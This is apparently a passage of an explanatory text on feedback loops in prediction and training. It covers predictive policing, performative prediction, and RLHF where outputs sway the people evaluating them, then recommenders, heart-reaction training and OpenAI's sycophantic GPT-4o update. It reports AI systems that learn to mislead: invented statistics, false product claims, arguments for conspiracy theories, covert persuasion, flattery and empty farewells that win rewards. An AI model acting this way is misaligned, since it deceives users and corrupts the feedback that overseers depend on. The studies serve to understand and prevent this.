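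Sharpened sampling makes real data less effective. Suppose the true share is 70%, the learner squares its probabilities before sampling, and 10% of its data is real. Its estimate then settles near 97% or near 8%, depending on the early draws. Raising the proportion of real data to 30% removes the lower outcome, but the estimate still settles near 90%.

### Patrols that find crime where they go

In the urn example, the learner makes up its own data. A similar loop can arise when every recorded event is real but the system's output determines where people look for them. For example, predictive policing software uses past crime records to choose where to send patrols, and the patrols then add the crimes they find to those records.

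Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, use an urn of coloured balls to model a single officer who covers two areas. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows the area. The officer visits the area that matches a randomly drawn ball and adds another ball of that colour only after finding a crime there. If both areas have the same crime rate, the model is a slower version of Pólya's urn. The long-run split of patrols is then random, and only the initial records influence it.

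If the two areas' crime rates differ, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol, even when the rates are as close as 10% and 11%. This happens because the higher-crime area gets more visits and each visit there also finds more crime on average. The process can be very slow, however. With rates of 10% and 11%, the higher-crime area's records must grow roughly 100 billion-fold for the ratio of the lower-crime area's records to its own to fall tenfold. Until then, chance differences in the early records affect where patrols go more than the difference in crime does.

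Discarding old records speeds up the process, because the estimate then depends more on recent ones. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations based on Oakland, California, in which each record had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. One area started with 609 recorded incidents and another with 7, although estimates from public health data put daily drug offences at 3.69 and 2.36. Patrols allocated in proportion to those estimates would have spent 61% of their time in the first area, but the simulated patrols ended up spending all of their time there.

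Residents also report crimes, and their reports don't depend on where the patrols go. These reports reduce the error but don't remove it. If the model gives equal weight to reports and to crimes found by patrols, it sends about 66% of patrols to the first Oakland area instead of 61%.

Ensign and colleagues correct for patrols observing some areas more than others. If 90% of patrols go to area A, the system discards 90% of the crimes that patrols find there, and only 10% of those they find in area B. A crime then has the same chance of being found and kept in either area (0.9 × 0.1 in A and 0.1 × 0.9 in B), so the remaining records reflect the crime rates. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give more weight to people who were less likely to be in the sample.

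The correction doesn't require changing the software. Ensign and colleagues applied it to the data going into PredPol, a commercial system, and ran 300 one-year simulations. The predictions then fluctuated widely around the right split. The method assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and the researchers warn that it may fail if that assumption is wrong. It also can't provide any information about an area that no patrol ever visits.

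### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can also change the event it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative. They give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Their simplest model, with numbers added here, shows what happens when the bank keeps retraining. Suppose 60% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank forecast 50%, and each additional percentage point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to the default rate. The bank starts by forecasting 50% and observes 60%. Next it forecasts 60% and observes 63%, then forecasts 63% and observes 63.9%. The process settles at 64.3%, where forecast and outcome agree.

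A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if small changes to the model cause small enough changes in the data, and if the measure of error is smooth and curves upward strongly enough. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

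A stable model may not have the smallest possible error. A *performatively optimal* model has the smallest error when each candidate is tested on the data that it would itself produce. In the bank's case, the optimal forecast is 75%, even though only 67.5% of the borrowers would then default. Overstating the risk drives up defaults and makes the outcome easier to predict, which lowers the average squared error from 0.230 to 0.225. A bank that cared only about this measure would have a reason to exaggerate the risk. The two models are close here, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal.

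### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Forecasters are *calibrated* if events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an efficient learning method can always produce calibrated forecasts, no matter how the forecasts influence the outcomes, but these forecasts may be useless.

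In Perdomo's example, a forecaster gives the probability *p* of some event. If *p* is at most 50%, the event happens with probability *p* plus one percentage point. If *p* is higher, it happens with probability *p* minus one point, so no single forecast is exactly right. But a forecaster can choose at random between 50% and a slightly higher figure. The event then happens about 51% of the time after the 50% forecast and about 49% after the higher one. Because the two forecasts are almost identical, together they look like a forecast of 50% for something that happens half the time.

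The forecaster can get arbitrarily close to perfect calibration by moving the two figures closer together, at least on tests that treat nearly equal forecasts almost the same. A test that separated the two figures exactly would still show the one-point errors.

The average squared error of these forecasts is 0.25, which equals the variance of the outcomes, so the forecasts explain none of that variance. A forecaster who always said 0% would be wrong only 1% of the time, for an average squared error of 0.01, and always saying 100% would do equally well. The calibrated forecaster has the largest error possible in this setting. Perdomo notes that someone who saw only the data might conclude that the forecaster was excellent and had no influence.

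### What retraining can still recover

Hardt's results are more encouraging. In his main model, the average outcome is α times a *stable signal*, which doesn't depend on the system, plus β times the system's current prediction. For a video platform, the outcome might be how long people watch a video, and the stable signal might be the video's quality. If β is between −1 and 1, the predictions settle at α/(1 − β) times the stable signal as the system is retrained.

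Suppose quality alone would lead people to watch one video for 3 minutes and another for 2. If each minute of predicted viewing adds 0.9 minutes of actual viewing, the predictions settle at 30 and 20 minutes. Both are ten times too high as measures of quality, but they still rank the videos correctly.

If β is 1 or more, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt shows that penalizing large predictions or rescaling them after every round can prevent this. With rescaling, the ranking recovers even when predictions influence outcomes very strongly. If a click depends 90% on the display ranking and 10% on quality, the bound on the remaining error in direction falls by at least a tenth in each round.

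This depends on the system influencing all the videos equally. If β is 0.5 for the 3-minute video and 0.8 for the 2-minute one, the predictions settle at 6 and 10 minutes, and the worse video ranks higher. Hardt's general formula allows β to differ between videos, but it then no longer guarantees the right ranking.

The urn and the patrols behave differently from Hardt's system because their learners get much less data. Hardt assumes unlimited data on every item in every round, so early luck can't decide the result as it does in Pólya's urn. His learner also estimates the outcome for each item shown, so showing a video more often doesn't by itself raise its score. The policing model adds up all the crimes found, and it eventually stops sending patrols to one of the areas. Estimating crimes per visit would remove the double counting, as long as the patrols kept visiting both areas.

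### Why growing agreement is not enough

In the bank's first three rounds, the difference between forecast and outcome fell from 10 points to 3 and then to 0.9. Some of this was learning, since the bank's first forecast was too low. But the forecasts themselves caused 4.3 points of the final default rate, so a chart of the errors would make the bank appear to have learned more than it did.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a predictor to reduce its error. *Learning* fits the model better to existing conditions, and *steering* changes the conditions so that they are easier to predict. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never challenge it. The final agreement is the same in these three cases, although the bank's influence ranges from none to total:

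| Influence of the forecast | Defaults when the bank forecasts 64.3% | Defaults if the bank forecast 50% instead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| 0.3 points per point of forecast | 64.3% | 60% |
| 1 point per point of forecast | 64.3% | 50% |

In the last case, any forecast would come true. The three cases differ only in what would happen if the forecast changed, so the bank cannot tell them apart by observing more borrowers at the same forecast. It needs some variation in the forecast and a way to rule out other causes.

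*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that language models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them in conversation and then learn the reinforced beliefs from new data. This loop may eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs. The paper reports sudden and lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT models. Such a loop would produce these drops, but a release can also change who uses a model and what they use it for, which could also reduce diversity. Even a real loss of diversity would not show that the beliefs people converged on were false.

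### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Disagreement between forecasts and outcomes can be misleading too. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people would react to them and change the outcome. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that some forecast must come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. On a graph of outcomes against forecasts, both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal where the two are equal.

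Repeated retraining does not always lead to a forecast that comes true. Suppose the delay on a road is 30 minutes minus half the forecast delay, because drivers avoid roads that they expect to be slow. A forecast of 20 minutes comes true. A service that first forecasts no delay, then uses each observed delay as its next forecast, will observe 30 minutes, then 15, then 22.5, and gradually approach 20. But suppose drivers react three times as strongly, so that the delay is 50 minutes minus 1.5 times the forecast. A forecast of 20 would still come true, but a service that starts at 18 observes 23, then 15.5, then 26.75, and moves further from 20 each time.

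Sudden jumps are common when people act on a forecast only when it exceeds some threshold. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 80% of a group of pumps will fail this month unless someone services them. Engineers service any group with a forecast above 50%, so only 10% of the pumps fail and the forecast looks badly wrong. After retraining on this result, the model predicts 10%, the engineers leave the pumps alone, and 80% fail the following month.

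No single forecast can match the failure rate it leads to here, but Perdomo's method can still produce calibrated forecasts. The model would forecast slightly above 50% in three months out of seven and slightly below in the other four. Over the seven months, half the pumps would fail, as forecast, but servicing them every month would have kept failures at 10%. A better forecast would give both figures, 80% without service and 10% with it. But once the engineers service every pump, they can check only the 10% figure against new data.

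## Human approval after the model has persuaded the evaluator

In RLHF, a model's output can change the judgement of the people who assess it, much as a forecast of road delays changes the traffic. Developers then train the model on that judgement.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually show evaluators two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, which gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). The usual link between scores and choices is the *Bradley–Terry* formula, a standard model of paired comparisons:

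P(evaluator prefers A to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Fitting means adjusting the scores until the evaluators' choices are as probable as possible. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins 88%.

In the last step, developers adjust the language model, called the *policy* at this stage, so that it writes answers with high scores. They usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving far from the original model. The best possible policy under this penalty follows a simple rule:

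new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(*r*/β)

The reward model's score combines everything that makes evaluators choose an answer, including the answer's influence on them. Suppose that being right adds one point and a persuasive presentation also adds one. Evaluators then choose a plain right answer over a plain wrong one 73% of the time, but over a persuasive wrong one only half the time. The reward model can reproduce these choices perfectly and still give the plain right answer and the persuasive wrong one the same score.

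Training favors persuasiveness or correctness, depending on which requires less change from the original model. With β at 0.5, each point of reward for a feature multiplies the odds of that feature by e², or about 7.4, assuming that the original model is equally persuasive whether it is right or wrong. If the model presents 30% of its answers persuasively, training raises that to 76%. On a hard question that it gets right 2% of the time, its accuracy rises to only 13%, while on an easier question that it gets right 60% of the time, accuracy rises to 92%. The reward for being right is the same on both questions, but the penalty for departing from the original model limits how common a rare kind of answer can become.

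One advantage of comparisons over simple approval is that persuasiveness shared by both answers cancels out of the formula. But this helps only if evaluators can still tell a right answer from a wrong one when both are persuasive. Developers also often repeat the cycle with answers from the newly trained model, so evaluators making later comparisons read more persuasive text than before.

### What happened to evaluators in 2024

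Wen and colleagues measured the effect on real evaluators, using models with about 7 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current ones. In the question-answering task, the model received a passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and a question with two possible answers, and had to pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of its tests (34 on average).

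The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One was a general model that imitated preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The other imitated people's judgements of arguments in this task. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the set.

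Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with Python experience then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, could consult the passage or run the code, and earned more for correct judgements.

| | Answers, general reward model | Answers, task-specific reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
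| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Highest possible likelihood ratio of an approval, before and after | 2.1, 1.4 | 2.4, 1.5 | 3.4, 2.1 |

Correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance for a choice between two options. The last row follows from the row above it and gives the highest possible ratio, which an evaluator would reach only by approving every right output. Wen and colleagues measured approval of wrong outputs on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the ceilings strictly apply only to those questions.

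Evaluators used their full three minutes on answers both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs after training (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Before training, the evidence the model invented was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it included plausible statistics, and the model's arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory. The model's programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which wrong programs now passed more often.

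When the researchers instead rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the cause was the reward signal, not reinforcement learning in general.

### A replication with the opposite result

The study's evidence is weaker than it appears from these numbers. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the study's training code cut the passages to a few hundred tokens before passing them to the model. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86 to 88% of questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

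Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both the model and the general reward model the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

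The original researchers replied that they set the limits deliberately, since real evaluators also lack time to check long documents. But their paper doesn't mention the limits and presents the setup as standard practice. The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem, with roughly a third of the prompts cut short.

Both results fit the explanation above. A model without access to the story can't become more accurate, so it can raise its score only by arguing better. When the model had the story, it could answer correctly, and training mostly improved its accuracy. The 2024 study is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it shows what can happen when a task is beyond the model and the reward doesn't reflect this.

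The replication covered only question answering with the general reward model and did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so it does not show whether people would judge the corrected model's remaining errors more or less accurately. It also does not invalidate the original measurement, in which people with access to the passage approved 70% of one model's wrong answers.

A separate experiment avoids the missing-text problem. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant that could always see the true features and prices of three products, which were hidden from the customer and the evaluator. Training on satisfaction at the end of the conversation steadily raised it, while the real value of the customers' choices fell until it was negative. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did.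 But another language model simulated the customers and evaluators in training, so this experiment doesn't measure how readily people are misled.

### How far a model can move a reader

Current models are very persuasive in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders on British policy questions. Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them, shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more.

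The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). An evaluator with three minutes to judge a long, dense answer would have trouble doing better.

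Persuasion is much less effective when the AI has to wait for the topic to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, it argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic arose naturally. After eight weeks, this moved support for a specific proposal by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader index of attitudes, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

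The gap exists partly because the covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it. Even the users who did encounter it changed their views far less than people who had the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument.

Evaluators lack this protection because their job is to read the answer and its argument. A smaller test within the same study comes closer to their situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

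The researchers also replayed 437 opening messages from the covert conversations and scored the replies with a publicly available reward model. It rated the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive replies to the same messages. Training on a reward model's scores may therefore discourage heavy-handed persuasion, but it would then favour arguments that don't look like persuasion.

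### When a changed judgement is a better one

An evaluator who rejects an answer, reads a sound argument for it and then approves it has learned something, and it would be unreasonable to discard the new judgement because the model helped to bring it about. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them.

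The likelihood ratio again determines how strongly human approval supports an answer. Researchers can estimate it by comparing how often people accept arguments for right answers with how often they accept arguments for wrong ones.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss science, logic and probability questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for an assigned answer. In the final round of the first experiment, on the questions where students were least sure, they adopted its answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. The difference was not statistically significant, so students were about equally likely to adopt a right or wrong answer, and their agreement was almost no evidence that the answer was right. In the first round, before the assistant had a track record, the rates were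 81% and 61%. Students were then 1.3 times as likely to adopt a right answer as a wrong one, though this difference could also be due to chance.

Beliefs about conspiracy theories show a similar pattern. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one. The great majority of the theories were false, yet people rated the arguments for them as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84). Large changes in belief were more common among people who heard the case against a theory, 16% of whom moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the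 case for it.

When told to use only accurate arguments, the standard model still lowered belief in the theories by 11 points, but now raised it by only 4.6. Explicitly false claims made up 5.9% of its case for the theories, down from 22.8% without the instruction. Careful selection of true facts may explain part of the remaining effect.

In all these experiments, researchers assigned the model a side, and in most they let it say false things. The results show that readers filter out little of the falsehood themselves, so the quality of their changed judgement depends mainly on the model's honesty, which is one of the things their approval is supposed to measure. The results don't show that approval after an argument is always worthless, because a model that argues only for what its evidence supports would produce a higher ratio.

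### The earlier judgement or the later one

Counting right and wrong answers can show whether an evaluator's approval is justified only when answers can be right or wrong. Evaluators also judge whether advice is helpful, considerate or worth following, and a model can change the standards they use.

Carroll, who also worked on the replication, had earlier studied this problem with Foote and other colleagues. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant has meanwhile soothed her worries about her health, she may be sincerely satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

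Their formal model lets a person's reward function *R* depend on a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's actions can change. Two natural ways to add up rewards over time differ only in whose judgement they use:

real-time reward = Σ *R*(action at time *t*, judged by θ at time *t*)

initial reward = Σ *R*(action at time *t*, judged by θ at time 0)

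In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories that will make him a believer. The first exposure is worth −100 by his original standards, and each later one is worth +100 by his new standards. Five exposures therefore total +300 in real-time reward, so a system that maximises this reward will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to this objective.

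Using the person's earlier judgement avoids rewarding the system for converting them, but it can preserve a bad starting point. If Bob is already a believer when the developers record his preferences, a system that maximises initial reward will keep him one. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's first preferences might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

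The mathematics can't determine whose judgement should count. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can also describe influence that seems desirable, such as teaching that leads someone to value a subject they once found dull. They compare eight definitions of alignment under changing preferences and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many settings. They remain hopeful about finding acceptable compromises, since people help one another without a complete theory of whose wishes count.

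Alice made her first judgement before receiving the advice, so it is independent in the sense used here, but it may be badly informed. Her later approval may reflect better information, persuasion or both. Treating that approval as confirmation that the advice was good assumes that her judgement improved, which the approval alone can't establish.

### Judging without the argument

Developers can try to remove the model's influence by showing evaluators the answer without the model's argument for it. This works best when evaluators first reach their own answer and then compare it with the model's, because the model's wording then can't affect their judgement.

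An answer without an argument can still sway people who see it before they have made up their minds. Jones and colleagues compared the effect of a conversation with an assistant to that of a one-line message giving the assistant's choice. The message persuaded people much less often, but they were no more likely to follow it when it was right than when it was wrong, so removing the argument did not make their agreement a better guide to the truth.

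Some outputs can also persuade evaluators without an accompanying argument. The programs in Wen and colleagues' study came with none, yet evaluators' approval of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. In an essay or a piece of medical advice, the reasoning is much of what evaluators need to assess, so removing it may leave little to judge.

Hiding the argument also removes any honest help it gave the evaluator. In the earlier example of a chatbot that showed its working, approvals had a likelihood ratio of 9.5, compared with 2.7 for plain answers. An evaluator who can't solve a problem alone may need that working to judge the answer. Developers can measure how much the presentation contributes by varying it separately from the content, but an evaluator can't use that measurement to identify which particular answers are wrong.

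### Judging after the consequences

Waiting gives persuasion time to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations with the AI, its effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The study measured political opinions rather than assessments of an answer, and people presumably forget sound arguments too. A delay is more useful if the evaluator learns something in the meantime, such as whether the television has an 8K screen.

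Real consequences can be slow, expensive or dangerous to wait for, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model as a *world model* to predict what happens after the user acts on the advice. Evaluators see this predicted outcome before they give feedback. If *s* is the actual state of the world, *z* is the user's state of mind after the conversation and *U* is the resulting benefit to the user, the two kinds of feedback estimate:

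foresight value = Σ P(*s* according to the user's beliefs, given *z*) × *U*(*s*, *z*)

hindsight value = Σ P(*s* according to the world model) × *U*(*s*, *z*)

Both sums run over possible states of the world, and in both, *z* affects what the user does, such as which television they buy. In the first sum, *z* also affects how well the user expects the purchase to turn out, so a model can raise its score by making the user too optimistic. The second sum prevents this as long as the world model doesn't take the conversation as input.

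In the shopping task, hindsight feedback made satisfaction and real value rise together. In a human study, assistants trained this way also led participants to better choices and greater satisfaction than assistants trained with ordinary RLHF did. These tasks suit the method well because a product either has the required feature or doesn't.

The method still depends on the accuracy of the world model. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors give the assistant no reason to deceive the user, since they don't depend on what the assistant says. But the assistant can still learn to recommend whatever the world model overrates. If the assistant and the world model come from the same language model, they may share a false belief, such as that a useless remedy works. The simulated patient then recovers, and the bad advice gets good feedback. The output hasn't influenced the evaluator, but the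 feedback still isn't independent evidence because it doesn't depend on whether the remedy really works.

Real outcomes have other limits. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice can be slow to appear and have many other causes, while some historical and political questions never get a clear answer. Customers usually see only the outcome of the option they chose, so they may be content with a poor purchase when a better one was available. Waiting also doesn't help if the output changed the evaluator's standards, since Bob will still approve of the conspiracy theories months later.

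### Checking against the truth

When somebody can find the right answer, developers can reward the model for correctness or tell evaluators when they were wrong. Feedback made a large difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation went on to follow a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Correction also worked for people whom a model had persuaded to believe a conspiracy theory. After Costello and colleagues told them about the deception and had the model rebut its own false claims, their belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started.

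An unreliable assistant can persuade people even when they get prompt feedback. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of students in the fifth round when they felt unsure about the question.

Ground truth also takes a lot of work to obtain. For the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, it came from three to five people with no time limit. An easier substitute can bring back the original problem, as when a program passes the two easiest tests and fails the rest. Checking the facts covers only part of what makes advice good.

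Developers can measure how much evidence an approval provides by checking a random sample of answers. Experts establish which answers are right without seeing the evaluators' verdicts, and the developers then calculate how often evaluators approved right and wrong answers. In the example at the start, persuasive presentation raised the approval of wrong answers from 30% to 75%. A sample containing 100 wrong answers would measure that rate with a standard error of less than 5 points, small enough to detect the change easily. The developers could then replace the outdated ratio of 2.7 with the correct 1.2.

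The audit would need a fresh sample after each round of training, because training can change the ratio again. Its result also applies only to questions like those in the sample. Experts can most easily check the simpler questions, where the model can also raise its score by being right. On questions too hard for both the experts and the model, persuasion may be the easier way to win approval, and the audit can't measure how often it succeeds.

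## Learning from the reactions of live users

Experts can check only a small share of a model's answers, and their time is expensive. Users react to a deployed model all day for free. They rate its answers, copy them, ask again or leave, and developers can turn these reactions into rewards for training the next version. Users then react to that version, and the cycle repeats. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes releasing a new version of its coding model every five hours, starting each cycle from billions of tokens of user interactions with the current version.

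Two distortions affect what developers learn from live users' reactions. *Selection* means that reactions exist only for what the system showed, and only from people who chose to react. A video that nobody saw has no clicks, but that isn't evidence that people would dislike it. *Influence* means that the output changed the user's mood, beliefs or tastes before the user reacted. Showing some items at random can fill the gaps that selection leaves in the data, but it doesn't remove influence, because flattery works just as well on people who received it at random.

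### Recommenders that shape their own data

Researchers studied this loop in recommender systems before chatbots were common. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) uses the term *algorithmic confounding* for what happens when a platform models its users' behaviour without accounting for its own recommendations. Users' tastes affect both what they choose now and, through their past choices, what the platform recommends. This makes it hard to tell whether someone chose a film because they like such films or because it was at the top of the list.

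Their simulation had 100 users, with ten new items arriving at each step. Every user got a fixed benefit from each item and knew about 98% of that benefit in advance. At each step, each user picked one new item based on its apparent benefit multiplied by a weight for its place in the list. The weight for place *n* was *n*^(−0.8), so an item in tenth place had to look more than 6.3 times as good as the item in first place to be chosen over it.

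The researchers compared four common ways of recommending items: by overall popularity, by matching attributes, by what friends had chosen, and by matrix factorisation, which infers hidden tastes from patterns in past choices. They also ran a random ranking and an ideal ranking based on each item's true benefit to the user. They measured how much similar users' choices overlapped by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen.

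When the recommenders trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then fell back to the level under ideal recommendations. When they retrained at every step, all four pushed the overlap above the ideal level, and it kept growing without a matching gain in benefit. The users who lost most compared with the ideal ranking were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's. Users' tastes were fixed in this simulation, so selection alone produced the effect.

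Selection can also make an item's success a matter of luck, much as early draws decide the outcome in Pólya's urn. Burghardt and Lerman (2021), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, simulated 4,000 users and 200 items, with a recommender that offered each user one item at a time and retrained after every round. When it always offered the item that the user seemed most likely to choose, the same item could be a hit in one run and a failure in another. In the simulation, offering random items some of the time made the recommender more accurate and popularity more stable, and users chose more of what they were offered.

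The loop affects testing as well as training. A common test hides some of the recorded choices and checks whether a model can predict them. Suppose 60% of users would choose film B over film A if both were equally visible, but the current system puts A at the top and 70% of users choose A. A new model that predicts A for everyone gets 70% of the hidden choices right, while a model that predicts B for everyone, the film most users prefer, gets only 30%.

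Accuracy on held-out data favours models that resemble the one in use when the data was collected. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a film website whose public data researchers often use to compare recommenders. The site recommends films by collaborative filtering, which relies on the choices of similar users, so similar methods will probably do well on its data. Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to at least record what the recommender was doing alongside what users did. In a preliminary trial, they found that reweighting the data to correct for the recommender's influence could increase the benefit to users and reduce the overlap in what they chose.

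### Training a chatbot to win hearts

One reason to train language models on users' reactions is that paid evaluators follow guidelines that developers wrote, and their preferences may not match what users want. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, therefore trained versions of Meta's AI chatbot partly on Love reactions, the heart emoji that a user can attach to a reply.

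Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart, but a large service still collects many. The researchers also found that new users whose share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, after allowing for how much they had used the chatbot that day. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

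Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart. Every reply without one counted as a negative example, although most users who give no heart are probably not expressing an opinion. The researchers then trained three chatbots that differed only in how much weight this reward had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared the chatbots in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

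| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score from a separate reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model distinguished poorly between factual and false replies, so the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style.

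Farewells increased because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Users often give a heart when a pleasant conversation is ending, so a good conversation leads to both the farewell and the heart. The trained chatbot said goodbye without the good conversation, and sometimes answered a greeting by telling the user that it had been nice to chat. As in the box game, the action in the records came with a favourable hidden cause, which was missing when the model took the action itself.

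The reward model nevertheless predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier chatbots, none trained directly on Love reactions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. It also correctly predicted that the version with the most weight on Love reactions would receive the most. A failure to predict users' reactions therefore can't explain that version's lower helpfulness score. Getting more Love reactions and giving more helpful answers were different goals, and Han and colleagues warn against approving a new model based on Love reactions alone.

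### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had run into a similar problem a few months earlier. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

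Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy either. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

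By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring that included user feedback, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

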